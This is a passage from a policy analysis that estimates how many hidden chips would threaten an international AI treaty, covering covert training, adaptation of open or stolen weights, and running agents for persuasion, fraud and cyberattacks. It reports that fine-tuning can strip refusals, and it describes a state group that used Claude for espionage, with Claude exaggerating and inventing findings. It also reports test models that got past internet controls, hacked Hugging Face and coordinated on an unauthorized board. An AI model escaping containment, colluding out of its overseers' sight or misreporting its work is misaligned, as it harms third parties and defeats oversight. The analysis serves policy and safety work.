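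A more useful goal is to match the permitted frontier. The Scher draft lets people keep using existing models, so the permitted frontier would be the best model built before the agreement. Matching it would take 40,000 H100-years if that model were Grok 4, or 62,500 to 125,000 if it were Astra, based on the guesses above. A government that already has such a model gains nothing by training another, but one that lags behind could gain a lot. The drafters think the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so the Chinese government would be more tempted to do this than the US government.

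Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a government that wanted to match the frontier lawfully could apply for a license. It would use hidden chips only if it expected a refusal or wanted a model without the safeguards a licensing authority would demand. Matching the frontier is therefore a weaker motive for cheating under a loose cap than under a strict one.

A rival would worry most about a hidden project that passed the frontier by a useful margin. Suppose that margin is a fivefold increase in training compute, about a year's growth at the recent rate. Passing Grok 4 by that factor would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 200,000 H100-years. Passing a permitted frontier of 10^27 FLOP by the same factor would take about 400,000 H100-years. Both figures are in line with the estimate by supporters of the inference-only plan.

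The project would also need many more experiments, since it would have no finished run to copy. Berg and Ho point out that large increases in scale require time-consuming preparatory runs, and suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Even with MiniMax's multiplier, a project to train a model with five times Grok 4's compute would need almost 900,000 H100e for a year. That is nearly as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate are unaccounted for worldwide. One government could hardly have hidden so many, though it might use fewer chips over several years.

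The fivefold increase in compute is an assumption, and the parties would struggle to agree on a better one. If doubling the compute were enough, a project could surpass Grok 4 using 79,000 H100-years and would need far fewer experiments. A project that trained with poor methods might gain nothing even from a tenfold increase.

### Whether pretraining still makes models capable

These figures would matter little if pretraining no longer contributed much to models' capabilities, and in 2025 there was good evidence for that view. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus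 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods.

Epoch AI explained GPT-5 by saying that OpenAI could get more out of post-training, but hadn't yet worked out how to do it on a much larger scale and was under pressure to release a product. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI describes Astra as its largest run ever, which supports that prediction. Axios reports that Astra is also the first model OpenAI has classed as reaching its "critical" level of cyberattack capability, so the company's largest run produced its most dangerous model so far.

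Astra doesn't show that pretraining was responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without ranking them, and a run on 100,000 chips could have included a lot of reinforcement learning. So the objection still has some force against a rule that counts only pretraining.

The objection is much weaker against a rule that counts chips. OpenAI's final training run shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but its yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The company had moved work from one stage to another, and it needed more chips overall. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers have to run experiments before committing to a long pretraining run. The parties could answer most of the objection by defining the reference activity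 as building a frontier model from scratch and counting every stage of its training.

That definition assumes the cheater has to start from scratch. The more of a model's dangerous skill comes from the later stages of training, the more a covert project gains by starting with somebody else's pretrained weights. A state with a copy of Grok 4's weights could skip most of the 40,000 H100-years and use its hidden chips only for the training it wanted to add.

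## Hidden chips used to adapt stolen or open models

A cheater can skip pretraining without stealing a model by downloading an open-weight one for free. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about 460 H100-years at 40 percent utilization. The number of hidden chips a covert project then needs depends on what it wants to add through post-training.

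### What post-training can add

The change that takes the least compute is removing a model's refusals, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon. Refusal training is "often easily reversible with access to the weights," according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. Removing refusals lets whoever has the weights use dangerous skills the model already has, but it doesn't make the model more skilled.

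Post-training can also add skills in a field such as biology or computer security, or teach a model to work alone for longer, which requires it to plan long tasks, use tools and recover from its mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that closed models now succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours.

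Post-training an existing model can yield large gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its existing V3 model, mostly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1, the model with which OpenAI had introduced this kind of training a few months earlier.

### Eight chips for a year

The strictest draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP but post-training at only 10^23. The lower limit covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, so a developer couldn't avoid it by calling the work continued pretraining. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have open weights. They think it isn't feasible to stop people from using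 the open models, but that it is feasible to stop large modifications to them.

In chips, the post-training limit is

10^23 / (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 8 H100-years.

Eight H100s, which fit in one standard server, could do that much work in a year. About 95 could do it in a month.

The treaty's drafters assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. Under those assumptions, the 16 H100e that the treaty would leave unmonitored could reach the post-training limit in 73 days. Someone could therefore break the post-training rule using only hardware that the treaty lets them own.

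The limits also apply to each run separately, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The parties would have to decide whether a series of short runs on the same model counts as one long run.

For the largest models, memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. The Scher draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The weights of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, take up about 1,560 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so holding them in memory would take 20 H100s. Training requires more memory. A project that adapted Kimi K3 would probably need an illegal cluster, but the cluster could fit in an ordinary server room.

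### What real post-training has cost

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that R1's post-training took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at rental prices, not counting the cost of the base model, V3. The H800 is as fast as the H100, so this is about 17 H100-years, twice the chip time equivalent to the treaty limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster of 512 chips could do that much work in 12 days. Whether R1 would have exceeded the limit in FLOP depends on utilization. At 40 percent, the total is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but below 19 percent, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, it is less than 10^23.

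Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it said that post-training had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. The Scher draft estimates V3's training at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a tenth of that is three times the treaty limit. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. If reinforcement learning used half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the whole model, it took about 20,000 H100-years.

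| Post-training | FLOP | H100-years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the Scher draft | 10^23 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, at 10 to 40 percent utilization | 0.5–2.1 × 10^23 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, if a tenth of V3's training | 3 × 10^23 | 24 |
| Grok 4, if half of its training | 2.5 × 10^26 | 20,000 |

The largest figure is 2,500 times the smallest, so "adapting a model" is too broad an activity to have one significant quantity. Only removing refusals might take less compute than the treaty limit, while broadly improving a frontier model might take thousands of H100-years.

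The benefit also depends on how much post-training the original developer did. V3 had gone through little reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek could gain a lot from 17 H100-years. A project that used the same amount of compute on a 2026 model would probably gain less, because the developer would already have made the easy improvements.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods to try to make the model as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The test assumed a skilled attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 57 H100-years, or about seven times the treaty limit. That budget is an assumption about the attacker,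 not a measurement of the compute OpenAI used.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology relevant to weapons, and another at breaking into computer systems. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with the open models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

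The model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it answered questions it had refused before. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1.

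After the computer security training, scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. On simulated networks, where an attacker must complete a long series of steps, every model failed completely without hints. Most failures came from trouble working alone, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

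According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the adapted model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They also didn't adapt the other open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. This strengthens OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had. But the parties to a treaty would worry about how dangerous the most dangerous open model could become after adaptation, and the study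 doesn't put an upper limit on that.

The computer security results are also dated. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The gpt-oss study is better evidence about what extra training adds than about what open models can do today. The extra training unlocked abilities that the gpt-oss weights already contained but did little to make the model work better on its own. But this is one result from one model, and R1 shows that reinforcement learning can do much more for a model that has had little of it.

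### How far open models trail closed ones

An adapted open model starts behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In computer security, the lag seems to be longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and found that it matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this second result less weight because it had fewer such tests. It puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 significantly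 less capable at computer security than the strongest closed American models.

It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a lag at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.3, a newer model. The tests differ, so the two results don't establish a trend. But AISI had warned that open models might not quickly repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The lag also depends on the open model. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

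These lags come from a race in which everyone keeps training. If a treaty froze training, open models would no longer catch up after four months, and the gap in capability would stay roughly where it was that day. Every government, and anyone else with enough chips to run an open model, would have a model about as good as the frontier had been several months before the freeze. In computer security, the lag might be closer to half a year.

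Slow negotiations would make this worse. If talks took a year and developers kept publishing, the models that were leading and closed at the start would probably have open equivalents by the signing. A company could also publish the weights of its best model after the freeze, which would close the gap between open and closed models without using any chips. A treaty that froze training would therefore also need a rule on publication.

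The parties would also need to know whether post-training could close the remaining gap. The evidence suggests that it sometimes can, as with R1, but often can't, as with gpt-oss. Cautious parties should assume that a well-run project could close the gap in at least one field, such as computer security, even if not in every field.

### Stolen weights

A thief who takes the weights of the best closed model doesn't have to train a model to match it. If the model were Astra, the theft would save the 62,500 to 125,000 H100-years that training it may have required. Moving the file would be comparatively easy, since a file the size of Kimi K3's would take about a day and a half to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection and would fit on a portable hard drive.

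The thief might not need to remove the refusals, because developers keep versions of their models that don't refuse. Wallace and colleagues used one such version of o3 for comparison. Anyone who stole a version like this could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it.

Companies can make theft harder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. It concludes that protecting the weights against the most capable attackers would require much more investment over several years. An agreement between the United States and China would have to deal with those attackers.

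Some governments wouldn't need to steal model weights. Several American companies have frontier models, and a covert US government project could probably get the weights by asking for or demanding them. Although better security at those companies would protect the weights from China, it would not reassure China about such a project.

### Lower the tolerance or protect the weights

A tolerance low enough to cover these small quantities, such as eight H100e, would be unworkable, even though chips are the only scarce ingredient left to control when the weights are public. Under the rule that inspectors can reliably detect only losses above 3.3 standard errors, the count's standard error could be no more than about 2.4 chips. In a country with 2 million H100e, that is roughly one part in a million.

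Searching for the chips wouldn't solve the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute. Inspectors can still monitor known chips, one by one if necessary, and follow new ones from the factory. But the smallest data centers that satellites reliably detect hold about 1,250 times as many chips as the post-training limit requires. The Scher draft also doesn't require every loose chip to be registered, so even perfect compliance would leave some chips outside the inventory.

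The other response is to protect the weights and accept that counting chips cannot govern small adaptations. This is more realistic for closed models, because a few companies hold the weights and inspectors could check their security. It does nothing about weights that are already public. For those, the parties would have to rely on other controls or accept that anyone with a server can adapt them.

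The parties could still keep the 10^23 limit as a legal rule without using it to set the tolerance. If a whistleblower reported an illegal project on a single server, the rule would give inspectors grounds to stop the project, even though the count could never have revealed it.

Chip counts become more useful when the adaptation is large. A project that stole a frontier model and then repeated reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's would need about 20,000 H100e for a year, half of what it would need to train the whole model. On these figures, parties who think theft is likely would set the significant quantity for advancing the frontier at about half what it would be if the weights were secure.

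## Hidden chips used to run many copies for attacks and persuasion

Someone who already has a dangerous model, whether downloaded, stolen or adapted, needs hidden chips only to run it. The number of chips depends on the model's size, how many copies have to run at once and how fast each copy has to generate text. Developers usually call a copy an agent if it carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

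### The chips behind a thousand agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every weight it uses, so Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts 2 FLOP per parameter (another word for a weight). Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only these active parameters enter the sum:

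FLOP per second = agents × tokens per second × 2 × active parameters

Suppose that 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second, using a model with 40 billion active parameters. They need

1,000 × 50 × 2 × 40 × 10^9 = 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Four H100s could do that at full speed. At 10 percent utilization it takes 40, and 30,000 agents take 1,200.

Utilization is lower than the 40 percent assumed for training because of memory. Before an H100 can write a token, it has to fetch the model's weights, and the fetch takes as long for one conversation as for a hundred. For the simplest case, in which one chip holds the whole model, Erdil gives the time per token as the larger of two terms:

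time per token = max(bytes of weights / memory speed, 2 × parameters × conversations / chip speed).

The chip is fully busy when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so with two bytes per weight it needs about 300 simultaneous conversations to stay fully busy. With only 30, utilization falls to 10 percent. Larger models have to be spread over several chips, which also wait for one another. Erdil's opening example is a hypothetical service with 15 percent utilization.

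Agents also read web pages, code and each other's messages. Reading a new token takes the same arithmetic as writing one, but a model can read many tokens at once, which raises utilization. A service can also store the results of processing a text and reuse them when the same text comes up again. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day of its public service in February 2025. The service took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of which it had already processed and stored, and wrote 168 billion, so it read about 1.6 new tokens for each one it wrote. If reading runs at 40 percent utilization, including it raises the estimate of 40 H100s to 56 and the estimate of 1,200 to about 1,700.

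The memory needed to hold a model sets a minimum number of chips. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists DeepSeek's R1 model at 670 billion parameters, most of them inactive for any given token. At one byte each, the weights require nine H100s, even for a single agent. This minimum hardly matters for 1,000 agents, because 40 H100s have 3,200 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the weights leaves about 2.5 gigabytes per agent for the text it is working on, which could be too little for agents that work for hours and keep long records. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the model in DeepSeek's service had only about 5,000 tokens of text in memory, on average, as it wrote each token.

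### Checking the sum against real services

DeepSeek's figures can also be used to check the result. The company put the day's cost at $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour, which implies an average of 1,814 H800s. Together they generated 1.94 million tokens per second, or about 1,070 each, while also processing input. At that rate, 1,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each would need 47 chips. The models were V3 and R1, which have 37 billion active parameters, so the comparison is close.

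However, DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, and generating text faster takes more chips per user. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a trade-off between each user's speed and a chip's total output. When SemiAnalysis tested R1 at 54 tokens per second per user, each H100 produced 554 tokens per second in total. At 100 tokens per second per user, the total fell to 149, so an agent that writes almost twice as fast needs about seven times as many chips.

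| Basis of the estimate | Chips for 1,000 agents | Chips for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only, at 10 percent utilization | 40 | 1,200 |
| Writing and reading | 56 | 1,700 |
| DeepSeek's service, at its slower speed per user | 47 | 1,400 |
| Test of R1 on H100s | 90 or more | 2,700 or more |

The last row is marked "or more" because the test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. If the 554 tokens include those the model read, 1,000 agents that read this much would need about 800 H100s. DeepSeek's figures are a better guide because they separate reading from writing, but they come from a large service that was running efficiently, and a small hidden site might do worse.

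Newer chips make a bigger difference than any of this. In the same test, each of Nvidia's GB200 chips produced 6,310 tokens per second, more than 11 times as many as an H100. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, which used shorter prompts and the related B200 chip, shows an 18-fold difference. If inspectors counted a GB200 as 2.5 H100e, based on its arithmetic speed, 1,000 H100e of missing GB200s could run four or five times as many agents as 1,000 missing H100s. A tolerance aimed at misuse would therefore need a different conversion rate from one aimed at training.

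### Persuasion and fraud

More chips do more harm only if nothing else runs out first. There is good evidence about how persuasive one conversation can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, with 18,978 text conversations in all. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human persuader. The median chat in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

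Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants shifted them by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it. Across all groups, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true made little difference. A covert campaign whose agents had to pass as humans would therefore lose much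 of the advantage.

A conversation with six replies of 294 words each requires the model to generate about 2,350 tokens. At DeepSeek's rate, one H800 could generate the replies for 39,000 such conversations a day, so a campaign would need about 42 chips to hold one with each of 50 million voters within a month. It might need two or three times as many if most people chatted in the evening, and ten times as many, or a few hundred chips, if the model had ten times the active parameters.

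The campaign would run out of willing listeners long before it ran out of chips. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would otherwise talk to a political chatbot for 14 minutes. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. A campaign could repeat the conversations, and 42 chips could cover the whole electorate every month, but only if people kept talking to the chatbot.

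None of these experiments tested fraud, but the fourth came closest. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that scams have always been limited by the number of people available to run them. A person can hold about six ten-minute conversations in an hour, while one H800 could generate enough text for about 1,600. Fraud should therefore grow with compute for longer than political persuasion does, since a scammer can profit even if few people respond. But the scammer still has to reach the victims and collect the money.

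### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude models against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, with people choosing the targets and approving the main steps.

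At the peak, the group's software sent several requests per second. Anthropic did not say how long the requests were. If there were five per second, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, DeepSeek's machines could have handled them with 14 to 28 chips, depending on how much of the input was already stored. Claude models may be considerably larger than DeepSeek's, so the actual number of chips could have been in the low hundreds.

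The second operation had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

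By the estimates above, 1,200 agents would need about 60 to 110 H100s if the model had 40 billion active parameters, and roughly 600 to 1,100 if it had 400 billion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the main model was comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, whose size is secret. The agents may not all have been working at once, and nobody knows whether a smaller group could have done the same damage.

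Whether more agents would do proportionally more damage depends partly on how many people are available to supervise them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At that rate, one operator could supervise between 6 and 120 such attacks at once, and 30,000 agents attacking separately would need at least 250 operators. The reviews were necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work. Human supervision now looks like a weaker limit than it did in 2025, because hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated an attack without it.

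Attackers could also run short of weaknesses to exploit. Epoch AI estimates that each working Firefox attack costs roughly $1,000, which is equivalent to 500 chip-hours at $2 each. If chip time were the whole cost, 1,000 chips could produce 48 such attacks a day, far more than the number of security fixes attackers would have available to work from. But there are many other programs to attack, so extra chips are probably more useful for cyberattacks than for persuasion.

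### Biological weapons

The number of chips hardly matters for help with a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

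Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, but chance could explain the difference. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

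The participants used little computing power. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and nobody used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Even if all 77 had used that many, nine H800s working at DeepSeek's rate could have generated all the tokens in about three hours. Those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues could test this. A lack of practical skill held people back, as did wrong answers from the models in one task.

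This trial cannot show that AI adds little to the danger, because so few people finished that it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also novices with only four hours' training in using AI, and later models may be more helpful. But a better model would make each conversation more useful without requiring many more conversations, so the significant quantity for this harm is the roughly nine chips needed to hold the model, or fewer if a smaller model would do.

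### What misuse implies for the tolerance

A tolerance set by misuse would therefore range from tens of chips, for something like GTG-1002, to one or two thousand, for 30,000 agents. In the country with 2 million H100e, the count's standard error could be at most about 360 chips, or one in 5,500, for inspectors to reliably notice 1,200 missing. The earlier example assumed an error of one in a hundred. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave activities of this size out of their verification scheme so that inspectors do not intrude on them.

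More frequent counts would not help much, because the conversion time for a finished model may be only hours. An espionage campaign that needs 1,200 chips for a month could instead use 100 chips for a year, but attacks timed for an election or a war could not be spread out this way.

The number of agents is the weakest part of the estimate. We can calculate how many chips 30,000 agents need, but no evidence connects that many agents with a particular amount of harm. The two real operations involved far fewer attackers or targets, and neither shows what would happen with ten times as many. The size of the model is almost as uncertain, since the leading American companies don't publish it. A model with 400 billion active parameters would raise the requirement for 30,000 agents from 1,200 H100s to 12,000, not counting the chips needed to process what the agents read.

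In a war, a state might want to attack a thousand or more power companies, banks, ministries and hospitals in the same week. If each target took as many agents as joined the attack on Hugging Face, a million agents could attack about 1,400 organizations at once. The agents' writing alone would take 40,000 H100s with the smaller model and 400,000 with the larger one. A year-long training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 79,000 H100s, so misuse on this scale could need more hidden chips than training a frontier model.

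The number of chips needed to run a million agents doesn't justify a looser tolerance, because a state able to run a million could also run a thousand. The IAEA bases its threshold on the material needed for a first bomb, and the equivalent here would be the smallest campaign the parties consider intolerable. If that is one successful break-in at a government agency, a few dozen hidden chips are too many. If it is a simultaneous attack on a country's essential services, the threshold could be tens of thousands of chips, which a good inventory has some chance of detecting.

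## Hidden chips used for automated AI research in the AI 2040 scenario

A covert project could also use its chips to do AI research. Much of that research is a loop of proposing a change to a model's design or training, coding it, testing it in a small training run and using the result to choose the next change. AI agents already do parts of this work. In a fully automated project they would do all of it, so each better model would also do better research. If this sped up the loop sharply, the result would be an intelligence explosion, which might end in superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way.

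Training a model of a given size takes a definite number of H100-years, but automated AI research has no fixed total. The number of hidden chips affects how fast the research progresses, so how many are dangerous depends on how much progress the parties fear, how long the agreement has to last, and how much the hidden project can learn from others.

The most detailed attempt to work out how much hidden compute a deal could tolerate is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The paper is a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project does not expect governments to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, AI companies would have fully automated AI research and reached superintelligence in 2030. For the delay to hold, a covert project must need more than eleven years to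 do what those companies would have done in about one.

The deal makes all AI research public and slows the improvement of algorithms, but the parties keep building chips. AI 2040 favors progress through chips because chips are easier to guard than algorithms.

### How many chips the scenario leaves hidden

*Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips by finding the giant data centers and following sales records.

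AI 2040 also estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming both sides are competent and China begins a year before the deal. The median estimate is roughly 0.5 percent, with an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The estimate for a secret American project is about the same, but it is based on less research.

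In discussions of the plan, two figures in chips also come up. One is a median of 1.5 million H100e for the Chinese project, before allowing for detection. The other comes from a branch of the scenario that follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, which gives a common scale:

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100e, out of 200 million |
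|---|---|---|
| All untraced chips, in any country | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Chinese project, top of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chinese project, median in chips | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Chinese project, median as a share | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Chinese project, bottom of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The two medians would agree if the world had 300 million H100e when the deal began, which is plausible. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, cites the plan's projection that the stock will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. At that rate it would go from 200 million to 300 million in three months. The branch is harder to reconcile with the other figures, because its project has only a third of the median number of chips. Readers who take the branch as typical will think covert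 projects are slower than the plan's estimates imply.

Still, 500,000 H100e is a large fleet that could reach the loosest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in about two months. If the chips drew as much power as H100s, they would need about 500 megawatts, and a state would have to divide them among at least 50 sites to stay below what satellites reliably detect. Chips made in 2029 should need less power. AI 2040 predicts that inspectors would very probably find a project of this size eventually, and that lie detectors and better monitoring technology will settle the matter by 2040.

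### A model of research speed

According to AI 2040, half a million hidden chips would need more than a decade because compute drives much of AI progress and the covert project has far less of it than an ordinary one. In this branch of the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are doing AI research, which is about 200 times the hidden project's compute.

How much this slows the project depends on what research needs most. A common way to represent two inputs that can partly replace each other is

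speed = C^a × L^(1 − a).

C is the covert project's compute for experiments, and L is its research labor, both human and AI. Each is expressed as a fraction of what the leading open project would have had without a deal. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. Halving the compute cuts the speed by 46 percent if a is 0.9, but by only 19 percent if a is 0.3.

This estimate assumes that the leading company would have had half of all research chips, or 50 million H100e. That share already implies a concentrated industry, but Plan A predicts something close to a monopoly by default. The estimate also assumes that the covert project has half the leader's research labor and starts at a point from which the leader would need one year to reach superintelligence. Better AI helps both projects equally at the same stage, so the ratio of their speeds stays constant. The catch-up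 time in years is then 1 divided by the covert project's speed relative to the leader's.

| Hidden chips | a = 0.9 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 68 years | 31 years | 14 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 25 years | 14 years | 8 years | 4.7 years |
| 3 million H100e | 13 years | 9 years | 6 years | 3.8 years |

The scenario's hidden project is far too slow to succeed if compute is the bottleneck in AI research. Otherwise, even that project finishes well before 2040, and tripling its chips shortens the work by less than two years.

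Half the leader's labor is a plausible assumption for a project with a hundredth of its chips, even though AI researchers run on chips too. By the arithmetic for running agents, a tenth of the project's 500,000 H100e could keep about 125,000 agents writing if the model had 400 billion active parameters. The leader could run a hundred times as many, but most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish or repeating one another's ideas. If every extra agent were as useful as the first, the hidden project would have a hundredth of the labor as well as a hundredth of the compute, and it would take 100 years whatever the value of a.

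Plan A's estimate falls between these cases. According to Forethought, Plan A estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, the explosion would then be 25 times slower, so a project with 500,000 H100e would need 25 years to do what the leader does in one year. By the same rule, 1.5 million H100e would need about 12 years and 3 million about 7. These results match Plan A's expectation for the branch, but the margin for its median project is thin.

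The result also depends heavily on how much compute the leading company has. OpenAI's research fleet at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100e, was roughly 4 percent of Koopmanschap and Barten's world total. If the leader in 2029 had the same share, it would have 8.6 million H100e instead of 50 million, and the 500,000 hidden chips would need about 7 years instead of 25. The same number of hidden chips is therefore more threatening when compute is spread across a dozen medium-sized companies than when one giant company holds much of it, and the parties can't tell which situation they face from the world total alone.

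### What the measurements at Anthropic imply

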